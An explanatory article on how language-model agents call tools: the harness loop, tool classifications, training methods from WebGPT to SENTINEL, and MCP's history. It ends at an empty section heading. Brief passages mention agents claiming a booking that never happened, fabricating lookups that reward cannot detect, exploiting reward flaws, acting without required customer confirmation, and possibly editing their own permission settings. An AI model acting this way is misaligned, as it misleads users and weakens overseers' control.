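# Tool use by large language model agents: API ecosystems and game-playing agents such as Voyager

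## What it means for a language model to use a tool

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. In tool use, some of the text it produces is a request to use other software, such as a search engine, a database, a calculator, a web browser or a video game. The model writes the request in a fixed format, a second program reads it and carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input. A travel assistant that looks up fares works this way, and so does Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the building game Minecraft.

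Without tools, a model has only what it learned in training and the text a user supplies. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* that it therefore lacks current information, exact computation and a reliable way to operate other systems. Researchers began to fill these gaps in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's WebGPT browsed the web for evidence to support long answers, Google's dialogue model LaMDA used a calculator and a translator, and the TALM project trained smaller models to write calls to APIs. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other software, and most tools do little more than call one.

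Papers have used the word "tool" loosely. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition meant to cover all these uses. By this definition, a tool is a function that gives a language model access to a program outside it, and the model uses the tool by writing the call and its arguments.

### The loop around the model

The model receives a description of each tool, not its code. The description contains the tool's name, a few sentences on what it does, and a schema, which is a list of its arguments. The schema specifies each argument's name, its type (such as text, number or list), whether it is required, and sometimes its permitted values. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments.

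The harness, the software around the model, does everything else. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary prompted by a disagreement over terms at a research conference, uses "scaffolding" only for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs the loop. But it also records a broader use, in which the harness is everything except the model. The broader sense is simpler and is the one used here.

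A harness first places the tool descriptions in the model's input. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, they go into the system message (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), in a syntax that OpenAI's models were trained on. The descriptions therefore take up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, though this is not a strict limit.

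Then the model generates text. If the text contains a tool call, generation stops, and the harness parses the call, runs the function and appends the output to the context. If generation continued past the call, the model could make up the result, because a language model continues text with whatever is likely to come next, and an exchange rate is likely to come after a request for one. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, a retired guide, describes the early remedy, in which the developer's code stopped generation at a fixed string that marked the end of a call.

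*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-calling models, has a notation for tool use that can describe the whole loop with small changes. Let *x* be the context so far. The model produces text *y* from *x*. If *y* contains a call *c* = ⟨*n*, *a*⟩, where *n* is the name of a tool and the arguments *a* fit that tool's schema, the harness computes the result *r* = *eₙ*(*a*), where *eₙ* is the tool's function. The new context is *x* followed by *y* and then *r*, and the model runs again. If *y* contains no call, the loop ends.

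An agent, in the sense now common among developers, is a language model running in such a loop until its task ends. Hugging Face gives the community's shorthand as "Agent = Model + Harness". The model alone answers one prompt and stops, and it retains nothing between runs, so the harness has to resend the whole history each time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and harness together. An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space, which is the set of things it can do in its environment.

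### A currency question, step by step

Suppose a user writes that a flight costs 1,387.40 US dollars and asks for the price in euros. The developer has supplied two tools, described in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data:

```json
[
  {
    "name": "get_exchange_rate",
    "description": "Returns today's rate for converting one currency into another.",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
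      "properties": {
        "from": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter code, e.g. USD"},
        "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter code, e.g. EUR"}
      },
      "required": ["from", "to"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "calculate",
    "description": "Evaluates an arithmetic expression.",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"expression": {"type": "string"}},
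      "required": ["expression"]
    }
  }
]
```

The block under `parameters` is the schema. OpenAI uses that field name, while Anthropic's *Define tools* uses `input_schema`. The run then goes as follows, with an invented exchange rate.

1. The harness sends the model both descriptions and the user's question.
2. The model writes `{"name": "get_exchange_rate", "arguments": {"from": "USD", "to": "EUR"}}` and stops. Nothing has yet happened outside the model.
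3. The harness parses this text, finds both compulsory arguments and sends a request to a currency service. The service returns `{"rate": 0.8613}`.
4. The harness appends that value to the context and runs the model a second time, on the descriptions, the question, the first call and its result.
5. The model writes `{"name": "calculate", "arguments": {"expression": "1387.40 * 0.8613"}}` and stops again.
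6. The harness runs the calculator, which returns `1194.96762`. The harness appends the number and runs the model a third time.
7. The model writes that the flight costs about €1,194.97 at today's rate. This text contains no call, so the harness ends the loop and displays the answer.

The model ran three times and only wrote text. It chose the tools, their order and their arguments, and the harness and the two functions did the rest. As Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the model provider's computers instead of the developer's. In that case the developer doesn't see steps 3 and 6, but the model's part is the same.

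A schema catches only some mistakes. If the model left out `to`, the harness could reject the call. OpenAI also offers a "strict" setting that makes the model's arguments conform to the schema, which they otherwise do only on a best-effort basis. But if the model swapped the two currencies, the call would still fit the schema, the service would return the inverse rate, and the user would read that the flight costs about €1,611.

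If the model also has a third tool, `book_flight`, its final text may not match the state of the world, because it can write that it has booked a seat when it has not. Anthropic's guide to testing agents uses nearly the same example, in which the transcript may end with a confirmation, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Perception, reasoning and action

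Those three tools fall into three different classes. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre, CAISI, held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify agent tools. The participants proposed seven ways to do it, including by a tool's risk, its reliability and how well its effects can be monitored, but did not settle on a single approach. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* develops a classification by function. Perception tools let a model take in its environment (`get_exchange_rate`). Reasoning tools help it think beyond what it can do by generating text alone (`calculate`). Action tools directly affect the environment (`book_flight`).

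Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, applied this division to 177,436 public tools for the UK AI Security Institute, and crossed it with a second one. A narrow-purpose tool reaches a constrained environment, such as a single company's API. A general-purpose tool reaches an unconstrained one, such as the open web or a whole computer. Stein gives an example for each combination, all of them from servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to applications:

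| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets (Ticketmaster) | Reason through biomedical research questions (BioMCP) | Send cryptocurrency (Coinbase) |
| General-purpose | Search the internet (DuckDuckGo) | Audit any website for accessibility (A11Y) | Operate a computer by mouse clicks (Desktop Commander) |

The bottom right cell enlarges an agent's action space the most. Stein's illustration is ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. A dedicated Drive tool gives access, obviously, but so does a browser tool with the user's login, and so does a code-running tool with the right access tokens. Once an agent has a general-purpose action tool, then, its list of tools is a poor guide to what it can do, and one has to ask about passwords and permissions as well. (Action tools of both kinds made up about 65% of use by February 2026, on Stein's estimate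 from downloads.)

The lines between these classes are not very sharp, at least for tools that accept a small language of their own. Wang and colleagues, who had drawn a similar division between perception, action and computation a year earlier, give the example of SQL, the standard query language for databases. One SQL tool can take a square root, read a list of names or insert a new row, depending on the text in its single argument. Similarly, NIST lists a calculator under reasoning and a sandboxed code interpreter under action, though either could multiply a fare by a rate. NIST seems to classify a tool by the most it could do, which is sensible if the concern is harm.

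Stein had a language model do the sorting and checked its choices against people's. Fourteen validators agreed with its choice between perception, reasoning and action 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Six experts agreed with its choice between narrow and general purpose 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3, so counts based on that division deserve more caution.

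### Borderline cases

Many question-answering products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches for documents that match the user's question and pastes the best ones into the prompt before the model sees anything. By the definition of Wang and colleagues, this is not tool use. The search engine is outside the model, but the call to it comes from the developer's code rather than from the model.

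The literature is inconsistent on this point, though. An earlier definition by Mialon and colleagues (2023) allowed for modules triggered by a rule, which would count the automatic search as tool use. Wang and colleagues remark later in their own survey that RAG can be seen as using a retriever tool, and NIST lists RAG as an example of read-only tool access. The strict reading is more useful because it distinguishes a system that searches once with the user's words from one in which the model can word the query, look at poor results and try again.

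An intermediate case is a setting in OpenAI's interface that lets a developer force the model to call a particular function. The model still writes the arguments, so this is tool use in a limited sense. OpenAI also advises developers not to ask the model for arguments that the application already knows. In its example, a refund function takes no arguments, and code inserts the order number. If a developer forces a call to a function with no arguments, the model has nothing left to determine, as in the automatic search, although it must still produce the call.

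A scratchpad, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is harder to place because the word covers two things. If the steps are just more text in the context, no outside program runs and there is no tool. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, build this separation into their mathematics. They write the probability that an agent with history *h* produces reasoning *z* and then action *a* as

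π(*z*, *a* | *h*) = π_reason(*z* | *h*) · π_exec(*a* | *h*, *z*)

The reasoning changes which action the model is likely to take, and only the action reaches the environment. But NIST lists scratchpads among its reasoning tools, which fits the other sort of scratchpad, where the model calls a function that saves its notes and can retrieve them later. Anthropic publishes a memory tool of this kind, which the developer's application executes. *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024), another survey, describes a "thinking tool" that turns reasoning into a callable function. This tool meets the definition in form even if the function only stores the text.

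A calculator is a tool even though it changes nothing in the world, because it runs outside the model on arguments that the model wrote. But access to a calculator may not make the model an agent. Wang and colleagues use Russell and Norvig's older textbook definition, in which an agent perceives an environment and acts on it, and conclude that a model with only computation tools arguably falls short. The model would qualify under the developers' usage because it runs in a loop. The difference matters little, except that counts of "agents" based on the two definitions do not match.

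When a model writes a shell command, a line of text that instructs an operating system, and a person copies it into a terminal, the model is not using a tool, because it has no description of a tool and no harness parses its output. Anthropic writes of actions such as sending an email, "The model can describe these actions, but only a tool can perform them." The effect on the disk may be identical, and a person who pastes every command without reading it, and pastes every result back, is doing a harness's job by hand, but that person could have read the command first. By contrast, a coding agent that shows a command and waits for the user to press a key is using a tool, because the harness parses and runs the call and the person only approves it.

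### Tools, autonomy and goals

That check is independent of which tools the agent has. Stein separates action space, autonomy and goal complexity, three properties that people often conflate when they call a system "agentic". Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without outside direction, and it depends on how the system is configured. Alexa and Siri ask for the user's input at most steps, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work through many steps from a single prompt and has a mode that skips permission requests. Goal complexity is how high-level an objective the agent can break down and pursue over a long period. Stein attributes this to the underlying model, the size of its context window and its memory system, and contrasts customer service agents on older models, which handle simple requests one at a time, with research agents on Claude Opus 4.6, which stay on track through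 a long project.

Action space, autonomy and goal complexity can each change independently. The travel assistant's action space grows when its developer adds `book_flight`. Its autonomy depends on whether it pays at once or shows the fare and waits for approval. Goal complexity concerns whether it can arrange a three-week journey in which every booking depends on the one before. Removing the confirmation step does not improve a model that is bad at this, and lets it spend the user's money on mistakes faster.

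The separation is not perfect. Stein holds that goal complexity does not depend on an agent's tools, but NIST counts memory as a tool, and adding memory can let an agent finish longer projects. Tools can also affect autonomy. Claude Code keeps its default permissions in a settings file, and an agent with a tool for editing any file on the machine might be able to change them, unless the harness blocks the edit.

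## How models are taught to call tools

A model trained only on ordinary text is unlikely to write tool calls in the format that a harness expects. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) collected human examples because a pre-trained model would not have learned which commands its browser accepted. Beyond the format, the model has to learn the harder skills of recognising when its own knowledge is insufficient, picking a tool, filling in the arguments, and handling a result that may be empty or wrong.

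Developers have three broad ways to get a model to call tools. They can put examples of tool use in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. They can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of texts, in this case ones that contain tool calls. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Hu and colleagues date the rise of prompting to 2022 and 2023, fine-tuning to 2023 and 2024, and reinforcement learning to 2024 onwards, and they expect production systems to combine all three.

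The models studied from 2021 to 2023 are several generations old, and their scores don't indicate how well current systems perform. But later training reuses many of the mechanisms from that work.

### Forerunners: WebGPT and MRKL

Nakano and colleagues built a text-only browser for GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. The model could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a string on the page, quote a passage as a reference, or stop and answer. It started each step with a fresh context, so its only record of earlier steps was a written summary.

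OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with this browser, and about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrators' commands, then trained a reward model to predict the judgements. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Evaluators preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. They preferred them to the imitation-only model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Nakano and colleagues suggest that picking the best of 64 worked better partly because the system could visit many more websites and then choose among its answers with hindsight.

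Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, described a design from the company AI21 Labs in which a router passes each input to an "expert" module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a large language model. Their experiments tested how well a language model could produce the arguments for a tool call, by turning a sentence into an expression that a calculator accepts. They generated the training sums from templates, which needed no human labelling. After training on one-digit numbers only, the system made no errors on additions of up to nine digits, while GPT-3's accuracy without a calculator fell from 100% on two-digit additions to 9.3% on five-digit ones. The language model only had to copy the numbers across, which makes the result less surprising. Wording was a bigger obstacle than length. A model trained on numerals got only 15.6% right when the test spelled the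 numbers out as words.

### ReAct: examples in the prompt

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used prompting without further training. It put a few worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each example, written by a person, repeated a sequence of thought, action and resulting observation until the task was done. Formally, ReAct enlarges the agent's action set from *A*, the actions that the environment accepts, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all pieces of language. A thought belongs to *L* and is only text, so no observation follows it.

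For factual questions the environment was a deliberately weak interface to Wikipedia. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a page, `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence that contained a string, and `finish[answer]` ended the run. Here is an invented run on the question of whether the Eiffel Tower or the Brooklyn Bridge opened first:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
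|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the opening year of each. | `search[Brooklyn Bridge]` | Opening sentences of the page, which give 1883 |
| 2 | The bridge opened in 1883. Next, the tower. | `search[Eiffel Tower]` | Opening sentences, with no opening date |
| 3 | The date may be further down the page. | `lookup[opened]` | A sentence that gives 1889 |
| 4 | 1883 is earlier than 1889. | `finish[Brooklyn Bridge]` | None, because the run ends |

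ReAct's results on factual questions were modest. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, it answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for the same prompts with the thoughts removed. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without tools, scored 29.4%. ReAct did better than chain of thought on FEVER (60.9% against 56.3%), where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The best prompting method on each dataset combined ReAct with sampled chains of thought, but supervised systems built for these datasets scored much higher.

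Yao and colleagues also read a sample of the HotpotQA failures. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% came from bad reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from Wikipedia searches that returned nothing useful.

Thoughts helped more in tasks with many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts explain this gap. It attributes performance in ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test task, not to alternating reasoning with action or to the content of the thoughts. In its experiments, replacing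 words in the examples with synonyms was enough to disturb the results. ReAct nevertheless became a standard baseline, including for agents in Minecraft.

I don't think resemblance alone can explain the original comparison, because Yao and colleagues made the prompts without thoughts by removing the thoughts from the same examples. But a thought in a closely matching example also shows how to divide up the task, which is itself a hint. The criticism damages ReAct as a planning method, but it does much less damage to the loop of thought, action and observation as a format.

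The 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of three simpler kinds of prompt. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned these models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in correct answers, ReAct became the best of the four methods. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every way of prompting the 62-billion one, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every way of prompting the 540-billion one.

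### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help prediction

Those 3,000 runs all came from a much larger model with hand-written examples. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a model produce its own training data. It started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of ordinary web text. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. The method has four steps.

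1. **Sample.** A prompt with a few examples asks the model to add calls to a text. At each position the model assigns some probability to starting a call. The program keeps the positions where this probability exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum number, and has the model write several candidate calls at each.
2. **Execute.** The program runs every candidate and records the result.
3. **Filter.** It keeps a call only if the call and its result make the following text easier to predict.
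4. **Fine-tune.** It inserts the surviving calls and results into the original texts and trains the model on them.

The filter uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Let the text be the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ (a token is a word or part of a word), and let *c* be a candidate call at position *i* with result *r*. For any extra text *z* placed in front, the loss on what follows position *i* is

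*L*ᵢ(*z*) = −Σⱼ *w*ⱼ₋ᵢ · log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁), with *j* running from *i* to *n*

The weights *w* fall to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the text right next to it. Schick and colleagues compare two quantities:

*L*⁺ = *L*ᵢ(call with result)

*L*⁻ = min( *L*ᵢ(nothing), *L*ᵢ(call without result) )

They keep the call if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold that they set for each tool.

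For example, the sentence "The hall has 24 rows of 35 seats, so it holds 840 people at a time" could have the candidate call `Calculator(24 * 35)` just before "840". The probabilities used here are invented, and each word counts as one token. The five words from "840" to "time" have weights of 0.333, 0.267, 0.2, 0.133 and 0.067. In this example, the call affects only the prediction of "840", so the other four words contribute 0.582 to the loss in every case.

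| Text placed in front | Probability of "840" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 1.886 |
| The call without its result | 0.03 | 1.751 |
| The call and the result, 840 | 0.90 | 0.617 |

The smaller of the first two losses is 1.751, and 1.751 − 0.617 = 1.134, so the call is kept at a threshold of 1.0 but not at 2.0. Compared with no call at all, the improvement would have been 1.269, but 0.135 of that came from seeing "24 * 35" again, which doesn't require a calculator. Using the minimum excludes this part, which matters more for the question-answering tool because a well-worded question can reveal much of its answer.

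The filter scores a tool call by how much its result helps the model predict the text, which doesn't always match how useful the call is. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the text gives that length, scored 2.08. A useless calculation, dividing 85 by 23 in a sentence about 85 patients (23%), scored −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, scored 0.92 even though it returned a passage about a 1971 pop single. Schick and colleagues argue that some noise of this kind may be useful because it teaches the model not to follow every result blindly.

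After training, the model writes an arrow where it expects a result, and the program stops it there to run the tool. On three sets of arithmetic word problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Parameters | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6.7 billion | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 6.7 billion | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer | 6.7 billion | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
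| OPT | 66 billion | 6.0 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Toolformer with a calculator beat a model about 25 times its size that had no calculator. It trailed GPT-3 on general-knowledge questions, partly because it could search only once and could not reword a poor query.

Toolformer started a tool call whenever the opening marker was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, although Schick and colleagues describe the model as deciding for itself when to call a tool. On one set of questions, this raised the share of answers with a call from 8.5% to 100%. The method also used data inefficiently, as more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. Because the program sampled each call independently, the training data had no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input. Toolformer therefore could not have handled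 the currency question in the previous section, which requires finding a rate and then multiplying.

### Training on collections of APIs

A prompt can easily hold five tools, but not thousands. For *Gorilla* (2023), Patil, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called APIBench from 1,645 entries on three sites that host machine-learning models. Each API call in the dataset is a line of code that loads a particular model. GPT-4 wrote ten possible user requests for each entry and was told not to name the API. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the pairs of requests and API calls.

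Patil and colleagues trained one version of Gorilla with retriever-aware training, in which they added an API's documentation to each training request after the words "Use this API documentation for reference". The model could then learn to take the details of a call from the documentation, so a later change to the API would require a new document but no new training. When they instead trained Gorilla without documentation and supplied it at test time through an ordinary search program, accuracy fell by 21.5% on one site and 47.6% on another, because the search often found the wrong page.

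To score the answers they compared syntax trees. A parser turns a line of code into a tree, with the function at the root and its arguments as branches. For the call

```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

the function, the repository and the model name must match an entry in the dataset, while `pretrained` is optional and the comparison ignores it. If the tree matches no entry at all, the call counts as a hallucination, meaning that the model has invented a tool. If it matches the wrong entry, it counts as an ordinary error. With no documentation supplied, GPT-4 invented 37%, 37% and 79% of its calls on the three sites, and Gorilla invented 7%, 11% and 5%.

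This comparison favours Gorilla because Patil and colleagues split their data by request rather than by API. Gorilla could therefore have trained on the same APIs that appear in the test, while GPT-4 had to recall them from general training. The tree check also shows only that a call is well formed and names the expected API, since scoring doesn't involve running the call.

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, did run the API calls. They collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer services such as weather data and sports results, and kept 16,464 after discarding the broken and unreliable ones. To build their dataset, ToolBench, they first picked some APIs and then had ChatGPT write requests that would need them. Because randomly chosen APIs are seldom related, they built the harder requests from two to five tools in the same RapidAPI category or collection.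 They then removed requests that relied on APIs other than those picked, which left nearly 200,000.

Each request then needed a working sequence of calls. ReAct follows a single path, so one bad call can lead to more errors later in the run, and even GPT-4 often failed. Qin and colleagues instead used a depth-first search over sequences of calls. In an invented example, a user wants tonight's films in Leeds. The model asks a cinema API for "Leeds" and gets an error, tries "Leeds, UK" and gets another, and then calls a special function for giving up. The program returns to an earlier point, shows the model what it has already tried there, and prompts it to try something different. This time the model looks up the city's code first, and the cinema API accepts it. The search follows one branch at a time because a single working path is enough, and exploring every branch at once would require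 far more calls to ChatGPT.

The program made nearly 470,000 real API calls and kept only the 126,486 requests it solved. This kind of backtracking is safe when calls only read data, but it is poorly suited to tasks such as booking flights, because going back up the tree does not cancel a reservation.

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on these solutions to make ToolLLaMA. By their measurements, it did about as well as ChatGPT, which had generated the solutions, and slightly worse than GPT-4. It could also use APIs absent from its training if it had their documentation, and it matched Gorilla on APIBench without training on that benchmark. ChatGPT also evaluated the results, though its verdicts on whether a run had succeeded agreed with people's 87.1% of the time. *ToolGate* (2026) describes ToolBench as a widely adopted data source and benchmark, although the test is unstable because live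 APIs change or disappear.

### Reinforcement learning on whole trajectories

ToolLLaMA's training examples contain the situations that ChatGPT got into, but a smaller model makes different mistakes, which may lead it into situations that no example covers. Adding more examples does not fully remove this weakness of imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's text, its calls and their results. A program scores each trajectory, and training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the higher-scoring ones.

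Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, set out the mathematics of several such methods. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task *G* times and receives rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. Attempt *i* then has the advantage

*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / (*σ* + *δ*)

where *μ* is the average reward in the group, *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits on how far one update can move the model. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from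 the task. The method therefore needs tasks that the model can currently solve some of the time.

A trajectory also contains text that the model did not write. Let *h*ₜ be the history at step *t*, *a*ₜ what the model writes, *o*ₜ₊₁ what the tool returns and *θ* the model's parameters. The probability of the whole trajectory is

*P*(trajectory) = ∏ₜ *π*_θ(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) · *P*_env(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

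Training can change only *θ*, and only the first factor depends on *θ*. Developers therefore mask the tool outputs by multiplying the loss on each token by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if a tool returned it. The model still reads the outputs, but training does not reward it for predicting them. Without the mask, a successful run of the currency example would also teach the model to write "0.8613" itself after requesting a rate, which is the fabrication that the harness prevents by stopping generation.

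Toolformer, by contrast, was trained to predict the inserted results along with the rest of the text. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on so many calls and results is why their model improved at arithmetic even with its calls disabled. Learning results this way is harmless for sums, whose answers never change, but exchange rates learned this way go out of date.

Tasks for this training increasingly come from synthetic environments, because real services are expensive to call millions of times and hard to reset, and mistakes in them can do serious damage. Li and colleagues distinguish symbolic environments, in which ordinary code maintains a database and enforces rules, from neural ones, in which another model generates the environment's responses. Code gives dependable feedback, and a neural model can produce an almost unlimited range of situations.

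Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, as a customer service agent for an online shop. The agent looks up orders, cancels them and arranges exchanges, while a larger model plays the customer. Their system generates new tasks from the agent's own failures:

1. The agent attempts 16 tasks at a time, eight times each.
2. After every 12 such batches, a language model reads a sample of failed and successful runs and lists recurring faults, such as choosing the wrong one of two similar products.
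3. Another language model works out a sequence of calls that runs correctly in the shop's software, and then writes a customer's request that would require it. The request aims at a listed fault, for instance by mentioning a product that comes in several near-identical versions.
4. Up to ten new tasks join the training set, and the agent continues training with GRPO.

Since the calls run before anyone writes the request, each task has a known solution. The main reward is 1 if the shop's database ends in the right state and the agent has told the customer what it had to, and 0 otherwise. The test was the retail part of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, with customers and orders that did not appear in training:

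| Training | Success rate without fine-tuning first (%) | Success rate after fine-tuning first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 66.4 | 74.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 69.0 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks from failures (SENTINEL) | 74.9 | 78.1 |

Fine-tuning alone on 2,872 example trajectories did nearly as well as SENTINEL without fine-tuning, so imitation is still useful. Early in training, the agent left out necessary calls. Later, it tended to choose the right action but take it without the customer confirmation that the shop's rules required. These results come from one small model in one domain, with the same tools and rules in training and testing. They are evidence that the agent got better at using a familiar set of tools, but they don't show how well it would use a new set.

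### Needless and fabricated calls

A common objection to this kind of training is that the reward depends only on the final answer, not on how the model reached it. If a successful run includes a pointless search, training reinforces that search too. A model that invents a figure and happens to be right gets the same reward as one that looked it up.

The table above gives some support to this objection. Reinforcement learning on general tasks lowered the fine-tuned model's success rate from 74.3% to 68.1%, and Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model may fall into loops of repeated calls or exploit flaws in the reward. But the objection overstates the reward's effect on needless calls. A call that doesn't affect success appears about as often in failed runs as in successful ones, so its positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Training therefore doesn't systematically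 add or remove such calls.

Removing unnecessary tool calls requires a reward that penalizes them or a training set in which the choice to call a tool affects the outcome. According to Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning in the ReTool project reduced unnecessary calls by teaching agents to tell when a problem needed a tool and when their own knowledge was enough. SENTINEL subtracts 0.15 from the reward for each consecutive identical call, so seven repeats cancel out a success. The penalty doesn't apply to needless calls whose wording changes slightly each time. Benchmarks have also found the opposite fault in reasoning models that make no call when one is needed.

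Whether an agent can be rewarded for fabrication depends on what the program checks. SENTINEL checks the database, so it catches an agent that only claims to have cancelled an order. When the task is only to find a fact, the database doesn't change, so the reward can't distinguish a correct guess from a correct lookup unless it also examines the tool calls.

SENTINEL does check one kind of intermediate step. The shop's rules require the agent to verify the customer's identity before changing anything, and an agent that skips this loses 0.5. A successful run receives 1 and a failed run 0. With no other penalties, an agent that cancels the right order without verifying the customer therefore still receives 0.5, while one that verifies the customer but fails to complete the request receives 0.

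## The Model Context Protocol and the public stock of tools

SENTINEL's customer service agent had one fixed set of tools, and the researchers controlled both the agent and the shop's software. Commercial agents usually have to use services that other companies run, such as calendars, code repositories and payment systems. Each service has its own API, and each AI application used to have its own way of connecting tools to its model. Developers linked them by writing connectors, pieces of code that each translated between one application and one service.

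If 10 applications each need to reach 200 services, developers may have to write 10 × 200 = 2,000 connectors, and a change to one service can break 10 of them. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs only one adapter, for a total of 10 + 200 = 210. An eleventh application then requires one more adapter instead of 200 more connectors.

*「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article from the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, describes this saving as idealised. In practice, several people may write competing adapters for the same service. The saving also depends on how many applications use the standard. With only one application, the standard requires 201 adapters instead of 200 connectors, so a company gains little from it unless its competitors adopt it too.

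### From ChatGPT plugins to a shared standard

OpenAI tried two partial solutions in 2023. The first, announced in March, was plugins for ChatGPT. The owner of a service published a short file about the plugin and a machine-readable description of the service's API, and ChatGPT used both to write requests to the service. The owner didn't have to write a connector, but plugins mainly served one application, and OpenAI withdrew them in 2024.

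The second was function calling, which MCPowered's *OpenAI MCP* dates to June 2023. It standardised how OpenAI's models wrote a call, but the developer still had to write the function that carried it out. Other providers chose slightly different formats, so a tool written for one provider's models needed changes to work with another's.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. According to *MCP*, from the commentator's newsletter AI Central, the protocol began as a solution to an internal problem and came with a few example servers and software development kits for two programming languages. These kits are libraries of ready-made code for building programs that use the protocol. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft followed. AI Central partly credits the open licence, because competitors could adopt the protocol without giving Anthropic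 an advantage.

The models also had to improve. David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's inventors, said in a talk covered by ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* that at launch people could build little more than demonstrations with it, because models could not work for long without human help. Coding agents became the first serious use in 2025. They can run a program's tests after each change, and the results help a weak model correct its mistakes.

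On 9 December 2025 Anthropic announced that it was donating MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation (API Evangelist, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). By August 2026 the foundation had 242 member organisations, 52 of which had joined in the previous three months, according to its press release (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). A group of core maintainers decides which written proposals enter the MCP specification. The project has committed to two releases a year, in March and September (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

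### A tool call under the July 2026 specification

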